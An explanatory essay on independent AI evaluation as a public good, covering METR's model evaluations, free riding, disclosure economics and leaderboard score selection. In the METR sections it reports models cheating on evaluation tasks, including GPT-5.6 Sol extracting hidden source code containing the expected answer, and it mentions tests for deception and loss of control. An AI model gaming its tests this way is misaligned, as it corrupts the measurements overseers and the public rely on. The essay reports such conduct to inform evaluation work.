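# Independent evaluation of AI systems as a public good: supply, costs and disclosure

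## What independent AI evaluators do

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems by organisations outside the developers, the companies or groups that build those systems. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what somebody could use it to do. Some evaluations put a few hundred exam questions to a model, others leave it to work alone on a programming job for hours, and a few examine the developer's safety procedures. An independent evaluator usually tests the systems of several developers and reports to users of results, meaning anyone who uses an evaluation to make a decision, including customers, investors, insurers, governments and the public. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as a measurement infrastructure that all these groups share.

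Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems independently, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Policymakers nevertheless expect a lot from them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) named third-party evaluation as one of the main ways to make AI companies more transparent.

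### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from OpenAI. METR assessed whether this model, or the models likely to follow it within six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or acquire and defend the resources to keep running without human help.

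The work began when OpenAI gave METR access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also answered questions that METR could not test from outside, such as whether training had suppressed any relevant capability and whether OpenAI knew of techniques that would make the model perform much better. METR assumed these answers were true and did not verify them. Access before release is also limited in time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the Astra model but received four. According to AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days.

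METR then chose 170 tasks from three collections it had built up over earlier evaluations. Ninety came from a suite covering cybersecurity, machine learning and general software engineering. The others were very short software tasks and a set of demanding research problems in which the model has to run its own experiments.

A success rate on these tasks means little without a human baseline, a measurement of how people do on the same work. METR paid contractors to complete most of the tasks and recorded how long they took, so each of those tasks has a length in human working time.

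METR then ran the model by connecting it to a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. Each attempt could use up to 32 million tokens (fragments of words), the highest limit METR had used. Allowing more than 5 million tokens made only a modest difference.

To turn successes and failures into one number, METR fitted a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form:

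p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated h at 2 hours 42 minutes and the task length for 80% success at about 30 minutes, which together imply a b of roughly 0.8. On that curve the model would complete about nine in ten tasks that take a person ten minutes, and about three in ten that take an eight-hour working day. METR's 95% interval for h ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and much of that spread reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite.

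Interpreting the result took METR more work than calculating it. METR read through failed runs to see whether the model or the task was at fault, and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR scored runs in which the model had cheated as failures; counting them as successes gave 3 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected the past growth in the horizons of OpenAI's models forward on pessimistic assumptions, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger. That judgment relies on METR's experience that AI agents do worse in messy real settings than on tidy tasks, which no test in the suite measures directly.

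The same method can also fail to give a usable number. In June 2026 METR tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same test software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on the general trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

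OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve METR's posts on both models before publication. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that the review was informally understood to cover only confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR published the post on its own website and advised readers there not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

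### Developers, contractors and independent evaluators

Developers run most of the same tests themselves. Their staff can see unreleased versions, training records and internal incident reports, and don't need an outsider's permission. But they work for a company that wants to release the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

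A contractor brings outside skill, like a security firm hired to break into its client's network. The client still sets the task and usually decides who sees the findings. Brundage and colleagues note that developers' published safety reports sometimes mention outside testers without naming them, which leaves readers unable to question those testers.

An independent evaluator chooses its own methods and writes for readers other than the developer. This matters most when the evaluator and the developer disagree. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026), which had seen additional non-public material, wrote in its original review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This judgment concerns Anthropic's argument and leaves open whether the risk is low. A contractor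 might have reached the same verdict, but the public would have learned of it only if Anthropic had chosen to disclose it.

Independence comes in degrees, however. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluations, 12 labelled "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems that anyone can download and test without permission. METR accepts no payment for evaluations, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. NPR reported that METR has acknowledged this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in so small a field, because the people who know enough to test these systems have often worked with the people who build them.

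### The main kinds of evaluator

METR is one of a number of research organisations, many of them non-profits, that focus on severe risks. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It began inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and announced its move to a standalone organisation in 2023. Transluce, also a non-profit, studies how AI systems behave and builds tools for examining them. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them.

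Governments have their own testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues report that both have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. As of December 2025, government institutes were among the few outsiders to have seen material like internal documentation or a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer.

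Benchmark publishers build a standard test and score many models on it. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning puzzles. Their results are useful for comparing models, but benchmark publishers seldom look at how a developer runs its business.

Commercial raters serve people choosing a product. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an index and compares models' price and speed, while Vals AI tests models on professional work such as law and finance. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and ranks models by the votes.

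### Public goods, free riding and appropriability

Independent AI evaluators produce information, which is hard to sell. An older trade, harbour surveying, shows why. Suppose a surveyor could chart a harbour's shifting sandbar for £10,000. Fifty shipowners use the harbour, and the chart would save each of them £500 in damage and delay. The survey is worth doing, since it would save them £25,000 in all.

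One captain can read the chart without leaving any less of it for the next. It is also hard to stop people who haven't paid from benefiting, because captains can copy the chart or follow a ship whose captain has bought one. A good with both properties is a public good. A shipowner who waits for others to buy the chart and then copies it is free riding. If 44 of the 50 shipowners do so, the surveyor sells six charts at £500 and earns £3,000, losing £7,000 on work worth £25,000. The share of the value that a producer can capture as income, which economists call its appropriability, is 12% here.

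The surveyor can instead keep his measurements private and charge captains to pilot their ships past the sandbar. Captains who do not pay then get no guidance, and his income rises. But some ships will go without a pilot and run aground, even though telling them the depths would have cost almost nothing.

Whether many people can share an evaluation is a separate question from whether the evaluator can exclude some of them. An insurer who reads an evaluation of a model takes nothing away from a hospital that reads it too, and the same is true of testing software. METR (2026) released Hawk, its program for running evaluations on a large scale, for anyone to use, and the intended users include at least one government unit. METR could instead have kept the program private or charged for it. Whether an evaluator can exclude people depends largely on what it is withholding.

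### The score, the test items and the report

An evaluation produces a published score or finding and a detailed report, and it relies on a stock of test items. These are three different goods, and a recent case clearly shows the difference between the first two.

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its main estimate was about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A finding that fits into one sentence is a public good as soon as it is released. By the next day, the estimate had appeared in Spanish in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and on an Indian news site in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

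The report behind it ran to about 100 pages, and METR gave it to Anthropic in full. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. A detailed report is therefore a good that others can be excluded from, but in this case the developer controlled access, so METR could not have sold the full version to an insurer.

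Test items are the questions, tasks and answer keys used in an evaluation. An evaluator can withhold them from the public and from developers, as a private test set, and reuse them on successive models. Publishing them makes them less useful, because once the items or close copies of them enter a model's training data, its score reflects memory as well as ability, a problem known as contamination. A developer that trains on test items therefore spoils them for everyone, whereas a report remains intact however many people read it.

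| | Can many people use it without loss? | Can its holder keep others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Published score or finding | Yes | Hardly, once it is public |
| Detailed report | Yes, though wide release may help a developer's competitors | Yes, by contract and redaction |
| Test items | Yes for testing, but training on them ruins them | Yes, while they stay secret |

An evaluator whose business is publishing scores therefore gives away what most people want from it and can charge only for what it withholds. Why is less evaluation supplied than its value to the people who rely on it would justify? Can one organisation test many developers' systems more cheaply than separate teams could? How can an evaluator release its results without destroying the value of the test or the findings?

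## Why users do not pay for enough evaluation

An evaluation is worth money to a user who might act differently because of it. Suppose a hospital is about to adopt an AI system that has a 4% chance of being unsuitable, and an unsuitable system would cost it $500,000. A test that reliably revealed the problem beforehand would save the hospital $20,000 on average, so it should pay no more than that. If the test costs $400,000, the hospital will not buy it.

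### Adding up what users would pay

Other users may want the same result, and one test can serve them all. Economists usually credit Paul Samuelson with the modern theory, dating from 1954, of how much of such a good to produce. An ordinary good is worth producing when a single buyer values it above its cost. For a public good, the comparison is between the cost and the sum of what all its users would pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the condition for two people, and it extends to any number:

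r1 + r2 + ... + rn > c

Here each r is the most that one user would give up for the good, and c is what the good costs.

Suppose 100 users each value a test result at $20,000, and the test costs $400,000. The result is worth $2 million to them together, so they would gain $1.6 million from the test. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $4,000. But a user who bought the test alone would lose $380,000, so nobody buys it.

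Samuelson's condition also determines how much testing to do. Testing should continue as long as one more test is worth more to all users combined than it costs. A second test of the same system might be worth $8,000 to each of the 100 users, and a third $3,000. If each test costs $400,000, the second is worth doing because its total benefit is $800,000, but the third is not because its total benefit is only $300,000. The right number of tests is therefore two, although users buying separately would order none.

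Users could agree to split the cost of evaluation, but each has a reason to let the others pay. In the encyclopedia's example, two people each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If both contribute, each gains 25. If only one contributes, that person pays the whole cost and loses 50, while the other gains 100. Each therefore does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so nobody builds the station.

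Groups sometimes overcome this problem. If 25 of the 100 users signed a contract to pay $16,000 each, they would cover the cost of the test and each gain $4,000. If the evaluator also promised to cancel the test if anyone withdrew, none of the 25 would gain by leaving. But the other 75 users would get a result worth $20,000 each without paying. Every user would rather be one of the 75, so the group may never form.

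An evaluator also cannot simply ask users what a result is worth to them and charge accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody can observe people's preferences directly, and that people who expect to pay according to their answers have an incentive to understate what the result is worth to them.

### Selling information

An evaluator could shut out free riders by keeping its results private and selling them. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why this works badly for any information. Information is often expensive to produce and very cheap to pass on, so a single buyer can copy it and undercut the seller. Legal protection helps only partly, because staff take information with them when they change jobs and because using it tends to reveal it. For example, if an insurer raised its premiums for one AI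 system after reading a private report, its competitors could see the new price and guess the reason.

Even when a paywall is perfectly secure, a price that turns anyone away wastes some of the information's value. Suppose 10 users value a result at $50,000 each, 30 at $15,000 and 60 at $5,000, for a total of $1.25 million. An evaluator that charges everyone the same price earns the most at $15,000, when 40 users buy the result for a total of $600,000. That pays for a $400,000 test, but the other 60 users go without a result worth a combined $300,000 to them. A $700,000 test would still be worth doing, but no single price would cover its cost.

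Arrow expected private firms to invest too little in producing information, especially in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research. In his example, tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Manufacturers who choose the metal for that reason use the information, and so does an inventor who goes on to examine chemically related metals, but no workable patent system could charge them all. Evaluation methods spread in a similar way. Once METR had reported that a model extracted hidden source code during a task, other evaluators could check their own tasks for the same weakness without paying METR.

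Paying for evaluation is also risky, because nobody can predict what research will find. A customer who had paid METR to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would not have received a robust figure, because the model cheated. Buyers also struggle to judge information before they have seen it, which reduces demand further. Arrow concluded that government, or some other body that does not have to make a profit, would need to finance research. He acknowledged that such a body would find it hard to decide how much to spend and to ensure that recipients spent it well.

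### Proving that an evaluation is good

A seller of evaluations must also convince buyers that the work is sound. Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, studied this difficulty in finance, where entrepreneurs know more than lenders about their own projects and have reason to exaggerate. Lenders who cannot tell good projects from bad will offer only terms that reflect average quality. Entrepreneurs with good projects may be unable to raise money on acceptable terms, and if there are enough bad projects, the market may not exist.

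Buyers who can't tell careful evaluations from superficial ones may not pay enough to support the careful ones. Suppose a careful evaluation costs $400,000 and is worth $600,000 to a group of buyers, while a superficial one costs $40,000 and is worth $50,000. If half the evaluations on offer are superficial and the reports look alike, buyers will pay at most the average value, $325,000. Careful evaluators can't cover their costs at that price and will leave the market. They could make their reports more convincing by publishing their methods and evidence, but that would give away more of what they hope to sell.

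Leland and Pyle's answer was for the entrepreneur to keep a share of the project, which outsiders can observe. In their worked example, the market value of a project is

V(a) = K − (bZ / (1 + r)) × (ln(1 − a) + a)

where a is the share that the entrepreneur keeps, K is the capital the project needs, b measures the entrepreneur's dislike of risk, Z is the risk specific to the project, and r is the riskless interest rate. With no share kept, the market values the project at its cost and gives no credit for quality. An entrepreneur who keeps half instead of a quarter raises the premium over cost about fivefold. Outsiders find this persuasive because a large stake in a poor project would be painful to hold. The drawback is that entrepreneurs carry more risk than they would if they could simply prove their case.

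Leland and Pyle suggested that financial intermediaries arise naturally in response to such gaps in information. An AI evaluator could similarly insure the systems it approves, so that it would lose money on a careless verdict. But a non-profit with small reserves could not credibly cover a large loss. Owning shares in the developer would be worse than having no stake, because the evaluator would profit from a favourable report.

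### A designed market for evaluations

Better pricing is one possible solution to these problems. In *The Market for Evaluations* (1999), Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed a market for consumers who share their opinions of products such as films, cars and online messages. Somebody has to try each product first, and everyone else can learn from the experience.

"The Market for Evaluations" (Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 1999) identifies three problems. People provide too few evaluations because they ignore the benefit to others. The wrong people may evaluate first. The right number of evaluations also depends on what the early ones show, so nobody can set it in advance.

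A shortage of evaluation can arise even with only two users, Ann and Ben. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and one trial reveals which. Each of them would gain 10 from a good product and lose 12 from a bad one. Whoever tries it first can expect to lose 1, while the one who waits will buy only if the product is good and can expect to gain 5. One trial would leave the pair 4 better off in total, but each waits for the other to go first, so neither gains anything.

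Now suppose Ben would gain 40 from a good product and lose 20 from a bad one. He expects to gain 10 by trying it straight away, and since Ann still won't go first, he does. Ann then expects to gain 5, for a total of 15. If Ann went first, she would expect to lose 1 but Ben would expect to gain 20, for a total of 19. Avery and colleagues compare Ann to a king's taster, who takes a small risk to spare someone with more at stake a large one.

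Their remedy is a broker, which could be a computer program, that pays people to evaluate early. The broker needs to know the range of gains and losses among users, but not which user has which. It calculates how many early evaluations would be best for the group, then announces that number and a subsidy for each early evaluator. It sets the subsidy so that the next person beyond that number would be indifferent between evaluating early and waiting. People who would gain less than that person from waiting accept the subsidy, and everyone else waits for their reports.

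In the second example, a subsidy of 7 is enough. Ann can expect 6 if she goes first and 5 if she waits, so she goes first. Ben can expect 17 if he goes first and 20 if he waits, so he waits. Any subsidy between 6 and 10 would have this effect, and the broker's general rule gives 10. The broker has to announce the number of evaluators as well as the subsidy. If it offered Ann 3 and told her nothing else, she would accept only if she expected Ben to refuse.

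When people can try a product one at a time, the broker publishes a plan in which later evaluators try it only if earlier results show they are needed. This part of the design suits AI evaluation well. If a $40,000 screening test could clear 60% of systems, and only the rest needed the $400,000 test, the average cost would fall from $400,000 to $200,000.

Paying for the subsidies is harder. Avery and colleagues proved that an efficient scheme cannot always charge everyone the same price for the same thing, collect exactly what it pays out, and leave nobody worse off for taking part. In their example, an evaluator needs to be paid 7, and two other users gain 5 and 3 from the result. The evaluation is worth doing because the combined gain of 8 is more than 7. But an equal fee above 3 would leave one user worse off, and a fee of 3 raises only 6. An outside donor could make up the difference,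 or the broker could charge the larger beneficiary more if it knew who that was. The broker could also sell subscriptions before users know how much a particular result will matter to them.

Several of the model's assumptions fail for AI. In the model, evaluation is a by-product of use, so anyone who has tried a product can report on it at no extra cost. But a hospital that has used an AI system for a year still does not know whether the system could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. Finding out takes specialists, purpose-built tasks and often the developer's permission. A small subsidy to an early customer won't pay for that work, so the broker would have to hire a professional evaluator.

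Avery and colleagues also assume that evaluators report honestly and that their effort is fixed. The broker pays the same whatever the evaluator reports, which removes one motive for lying but does not reward care. An AI evaluator that saves money by giving a model fewer attempts can make it look less capable than it is. Avery and colleagues also assume that waiting has no downside, but a result loses much of its value if it arrives after the developer has replaced the system.

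Mistakes also have different consequences. In the consumer model, people keep buying a bad product that got good early reviews, and their reports correct the mistake. Bad early reviews of a good product can go uncorrected because people stop trying it. These errors are tolerable for restaurants, but if an evaluator wrongly clears an AI system of a catastrophic risk, the error may not be discovered until the catastrophe happens.

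### People who are not customers

The broker can charge only people who are in the market for the product, but many people who would be harmed by an AI accident or misuse have never bought an AI system. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. Samuelson's sum should include the value of evaluation to these people, but no seller can charge them for it.

Suppose a test for dangerous capabilities costs $400,000. The 100 customers from the earlier example value it at $1,000 each, because most of the harm would fall on others. Ten million other people would each pay 20 cents for the extra safety. The test is worth $2.1 million in total, about as much as the capability score, which the same customers valued at $2 million. But even if none of the customers free rode, they would contribute only $100,000, a quarter of the cost. Collecting 20 cents from each of the ten million other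 people is hardly practical without a tax.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues make a similar argument about AI safety across borders in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company bears the cost of its own safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits, and both companies and governments may wait for others to act. They note an exception called a "privileged group", in which an actor has enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. A government that expected to gain more than $400,000 from the test would pay for it alone. The world may still get too little testing, since each government would count only the benefits to its own country.

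Blomquist and colleagues also warn that safety work and capability work are hard to separate. Publishing how testers got a model to show a dangerous skill could help someone else do the same. The case for sharing a finding that a danger exists is therefore stronger than the case for sharing instructions for reproducing it.

Customers may have little reason to check risks even when they can. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which AI work keeps getting cheaper while human checking remains expensive. The paper argues that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on early because people could verify them in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks cost much more to check, and a company that skips the checks keeps the gains while others share the risk, so it may find it profitable to deploy a system unchecked. The paper recommends treating verification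 infrastructure as a public good. Its argument is theoretical and does not measure how much checking companies skip.

The evidence that buyers want capability scores more than risk information is mostly indirect. Commercial raters serve people choosing a product, while non-profits and government institutes do much of the testing for severe risks. This pattern would be expected if customers paid for capability scores and left risk to others, but it could have other causes. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its evaluations, so its lack of paying customers is not evidence of what customers would pay. Data on what the same buyers spend on each kind of test would be better evidence.

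### When private gain produces too much information

Information can be worth more to whoever gathers it than to society, the reverse of what the argument has assumed so far. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows this with a community that could pay an outsider to reveal which of several possible futures will come about. The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes Hirshleifer's answer to how much the community should pay: "NONE". The people in the example are all alike and can only trade what they already have, so if they all learned the future at once, they could not produce anything more. But a person who learned it before the others could profit at their expense.

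Investors in AI companies could spend money on evaluation that leaves them worse off as a group. Suppose a forthcoming evaluation will move a developer's share price, and a fund that knew the result a day early could make $1 million from other investors. Two funds might each spend $300,000 on private tests to learn the result first. Unless the earlier price change led somebody to invest more wisely, investors as a whole would be $600,000 poorer.

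Information can even do damage when everybody receives it. Hirshleifer found that too much information can reduce welfare, a result that the HET Website, a reference on the history of economic thought, describes as paradoxical. Insurance provides a simple example. Ten hospitals know that one of them will suffer a $1 million system failure, and they plan to share the loss at $100,000 each. If a test identifies that hospital before they sign, the other nine will back out, so the test removes the insurance without preventing the failure. But if the hospital can switch the system off in time, the test saves $1 million. The social value of a test result depends heavily on whether somebody can use it to avoid harm or make something better.

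Developers may spend more on some leaderboards than the rankings are worth to users. Suppose two chatbots are almost equally good, and a top ranking moves $5 million of sales from one developer to the other. Either developer would spend up to $5 million to win that place, although customers might be only $100,000 better off for knowing the order. The market could then produce too many scores that are useful for marketing and too few tests for dangerous capabilities. A general subsidy for AI evaluation would pay for more of both.

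Economists have not settled how to correct this problem in financial markets, where it is most familiar. Proposals range from subsidies for gathering information to taxes on trading, and the effects of these policies on welfare remain largely unexplored (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026).

### Whether results change decisions

The hospital's $20,000 valuation depended on its freedom to reject the system. Some critics of AI evaluation argue that test results do not change the decisions that matter for catastrophic risks. They say that no law requires a developer to hold back a system that fails an outside test, and that they know of no release that such a test has stopped. If they are right, these tests add nothing to Samuelson's sum, and funding more of them would be a waste.

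The critics also think that evaluation does harm by drawing money and skilled people away from campaigns for binding rules. They think it also shifts the burden of proof, because it lets developers carry on until somebody else demonstrates a danger, when developers should have to demonstrate safety first.

Defenders reply that regulation needs testers, because lawmakers find it easier to require tests when workable tests and people able to run them already exist. In 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration gained the power to demand proof that new drugs work, after decades of weaker laws had built up its role. Defenders also credit evaluators with helping to get recent AI laws passed, including the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They argue that the burden of proof already rests with the public wherever no law says otherwise. Legislators have to be persuaded to move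 it, and test results might help persuade them.

Testing does sometimes change what developers do. Brundage and colleagues reported that government testers in Britain and the United States had found safety problems that developers then fixed, although fixing a fault is a much smaller step than cancelling a release.

The critics' worry about reassurance is harder to dismiss, because an official who reads that today's model cannot yet cause a particular catastrophe may put off preparing for a model that can. Evaluators can reduce this danger by saying how long they expect a finding to hold, as METR did when it considered the models likely to follow within six months. But they cannot make a government or developer act on bad news. A customer who dislikes a score can buy another product, but the people most exposed to a catastrophic risk have no such choice. A test protects them only if someone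 with power over the system responds to the result.

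## Why developers test and disclose too little

Developers have the money, staff and access to run the tests that users do not buy. An argument in economics also suggests that competition would push them to publish the results. When buyers hear nothing about a product's quality, they assume it is worse, so every seller except the worst does better by disclosing. Economists call this process unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

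### How silence unravels

Suppose five developers sell AI systems of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each point of quality is worth $1 million to buyers. Each developer knows its own system's quality and can prove it at no cost, for instance by publishing an independent evaluator's report. Buyers know the five quality levels but not which system has which.

If nobody discloses, buyers pay the average value, $3 million, for each system. The developers of the two best systems can get $4 million and $5 million by disclosing, so they do. Buyers then know that the remaining systems have qualities 1, 2 and 3, and will pay only $2 million for each. The developer with quality 3 now gains by disclosing. That leaves qualities 1 and 2, for which buyers pay $1.5 million, so the developer with quality 2 discloses as well. The last developer gains nothing by disclosing, but buyers can infer that its system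 is the worst.

If markets worked like this, nobody would need to require disclosure, and evaluators would only have to make developers' claims believable. But in practice sellers often stay silent, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review by Dranove and Jin, treats the reasons for this as one of its main theoretical questions.

### Where the argument fails

Disclosure often costs money even when the seller already knows the product's quality. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) point out that drug manufacturers spend heavily on certifying new drugs, and much of this spending goes on disclosing quality rather than learning it. An AI developer also has to consider what competitors could learn from the report, which was Anthropic's reason for cutting METR's assessment.

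Suppose disclosure costs each of the five developers $1.2 million. The developer with quality 5 would keep $3.8 million by disclosing, more than the $3 million it would get by staying silent. Once it discloses, the price for the others falls to $2.5 million, so the developer with quality 4 discloses to keep $2.8 million. The price for the remaining three then falls to $2 million. The developer with quality 3 would keep only $1.8 million by disclosing, so disclosure stops there, and buyers can't distinguish its system from the worst one.

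Unraveling also requires buyers to know that a silent developer has something to hide. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it fails when some sellers have no information and outsiders cannot tell which ones. Suppose there are now ten developers, two at each quality level, and one of each pair has tested its system. Disclosure is free again. The five untested developers have nothing to disclose, and their average quality is 3. If the tested developers with qualities 1 and 2 also stay silent, buyers see seven silent developers with an average quality of 18/7, or about 2.6. The tested developer with quality 3 still gains by disclosing, but the two below it do not. The tested system worth $1 million therefore sells for about $2.6 million. The untested developers receive the same price, which is less than the $3 million their systems are worth on average.

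A commercial evaluator might prefer partial disclosure. In the model in *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a profit-maximising certifier designs its service so that only some sellers learn their quality, which leads to partial disclosure. A regulator that wanted buyers to learn as much as possible would instead choose a less precise test that more sellers took.

Buyers also have to notice that a report is missing and understand why it matters. Suppose 60% of buyers in the original example overlook the missing report and pay $3 million, while the rest draw the right conclusion. The developers with qualities 1 and 2 then stay silent and receive an average of $2.4 million per buyer. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, found that a monopolist is less likely to disclose a product's drawbacks when more of its customers are unaware that it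 might have any. The monopolist discloses more if it can reach the aware customers without alerting the others. An AI developer can do roughly that by putting a worrying result in a long technical document that only specialists read.

Finally, a developer gains from disclosing only if silence lowers the price customers will pay. Suppose the five quality levels measure how reliably each system refuses to help someone make a pathogen. Most customers would be harmed by such a failure no more than anyone else, so they might pay $3 million whatever the result. A developer would then lose no sales by staying silent, and even a small disclosure cost would deter all five.

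### Whether to test at all

A developer must also decide whether to test its system's quality at all. Suppose a test costs $400,000 and, before testing, the system is equally likely to have any of the five quality levels.

Consider first a market with no duty to disclose. If buyers believed that nobody had tested, they would pay $3 million for any system without a report. A developer could then test in secret, publish a result of 4 or 5, and hide anything lower. Its expected income in millions would be

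(3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3.6

This is $600,000 more than it would get without testing, so the test is worth buying. Buyers will realise this and become suspicious of developers that stay silent, so silence unravels as before. Once all developers test, their average income falls back to $3 million, and each has paid $400,000 for the test. None can safely stop testing, because buyers would assume an untested system was one of the worst and pay $1 million for it.

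Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose every test result they have. A developer that tests will earn $3 million on average, less the $400,000 fee. A developer that doesn't test has nothing to disclose. If everyone obeys the law, buyers know it isn't hiding a bad result, so they pay it $3 million. Testing therefore leaves a developer $400,000 worse off on average.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes it as a paradox that a seller will test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) similarly raise the concern that the disclosure rules US consumer agencies enforce, and liability for concealing the risks of products such as drugs, cars and tobacco, can reduce firms' incentive to research those risks.

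Society does not always lose when developers test less. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, drew a distinction like Hirshleifer's between learning a product's value early and learning something that can raise that value. The tests in the example improved none of the systems, so society gained nothing from the $400,000 each developer spent. Shavell concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure by sellers is desirable.

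A developer that must disclose its results will still test if it can use them to make repairs that buyers will pay for. If repairs add an average of $500,000 to a system's value, the developer gains $100,000 after paying for the test. If they add only $300,000, the developer will not test, and in this simple market it should not, because the test costs more than the repairs add.

That conclusion depends on buyers receiving all the benefit. Suppose the repairs are worth $300,000 to buyers but also spare other people $2 million in harm. The test is clearly worth doing, but under the disclosure duty the developer still has no reason to buy it. Without the duty, it might have tested in the hope of a good result to advertise, and found the fault.

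The conclusion also depends on what the seller knows before testing. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure gives the best outcome when buyers and sellers start with the same information, but not when sellers already know more, in which case voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. AI developers usually know more than buyers because they watch their models throughout training. A developer that suspects a problem can avoid a formal test and appear no different from one that suspects nothing.

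Heavier penalties for concealment may not increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that a seller can disclose less often when damages rise or when concealment becomes easier to detect. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product without a report, which makes silence more attractive. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that the threat of lawsuits over hidden bad news can crowd out the disclosure of good news, but that a stricter legal environment may still be an efficient way to get information to investors.

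Requiring developers to test as well as disclose prevents them from choosing to stay ignorant about their systems. It also gives them more reason to improve those systems, because buyers will see the results. But every developer then has to pay for tests, even when nobody can use the results, so the requirement can raise or lower overall welfare. It also has to specify how thorough the tests must be. Otherwise a developer could comply by giving its model a few easy tasks and very little time.

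Independent evaluators can sometimes have a similar effect without a law. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement, so those developers could not prevent a result by choosing not to test.

### Publishing the best of many scores

A developer that does test may still choose what to disclose. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper on certification, finds that when sellers choose the information they provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. A developer can also test many versions and publish only the best score.

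Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this practice on the Arena leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena. They sampled its contests between pairs of models from January to March 2025 and identified models that developers were testing privately. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared in fewer contests than they expected.

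Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the models are identical, because each score contains some luck. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is

E[best of N] = μ + σ × m(N)

where μ is the model's true score, σ is the typical size of the error, and m(N) is a known multiplier that grows with the number of attempts.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere vision model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, σ is about 11, and the formula gives the following gains from luck alone.

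| Identical copies tested | m(N) | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
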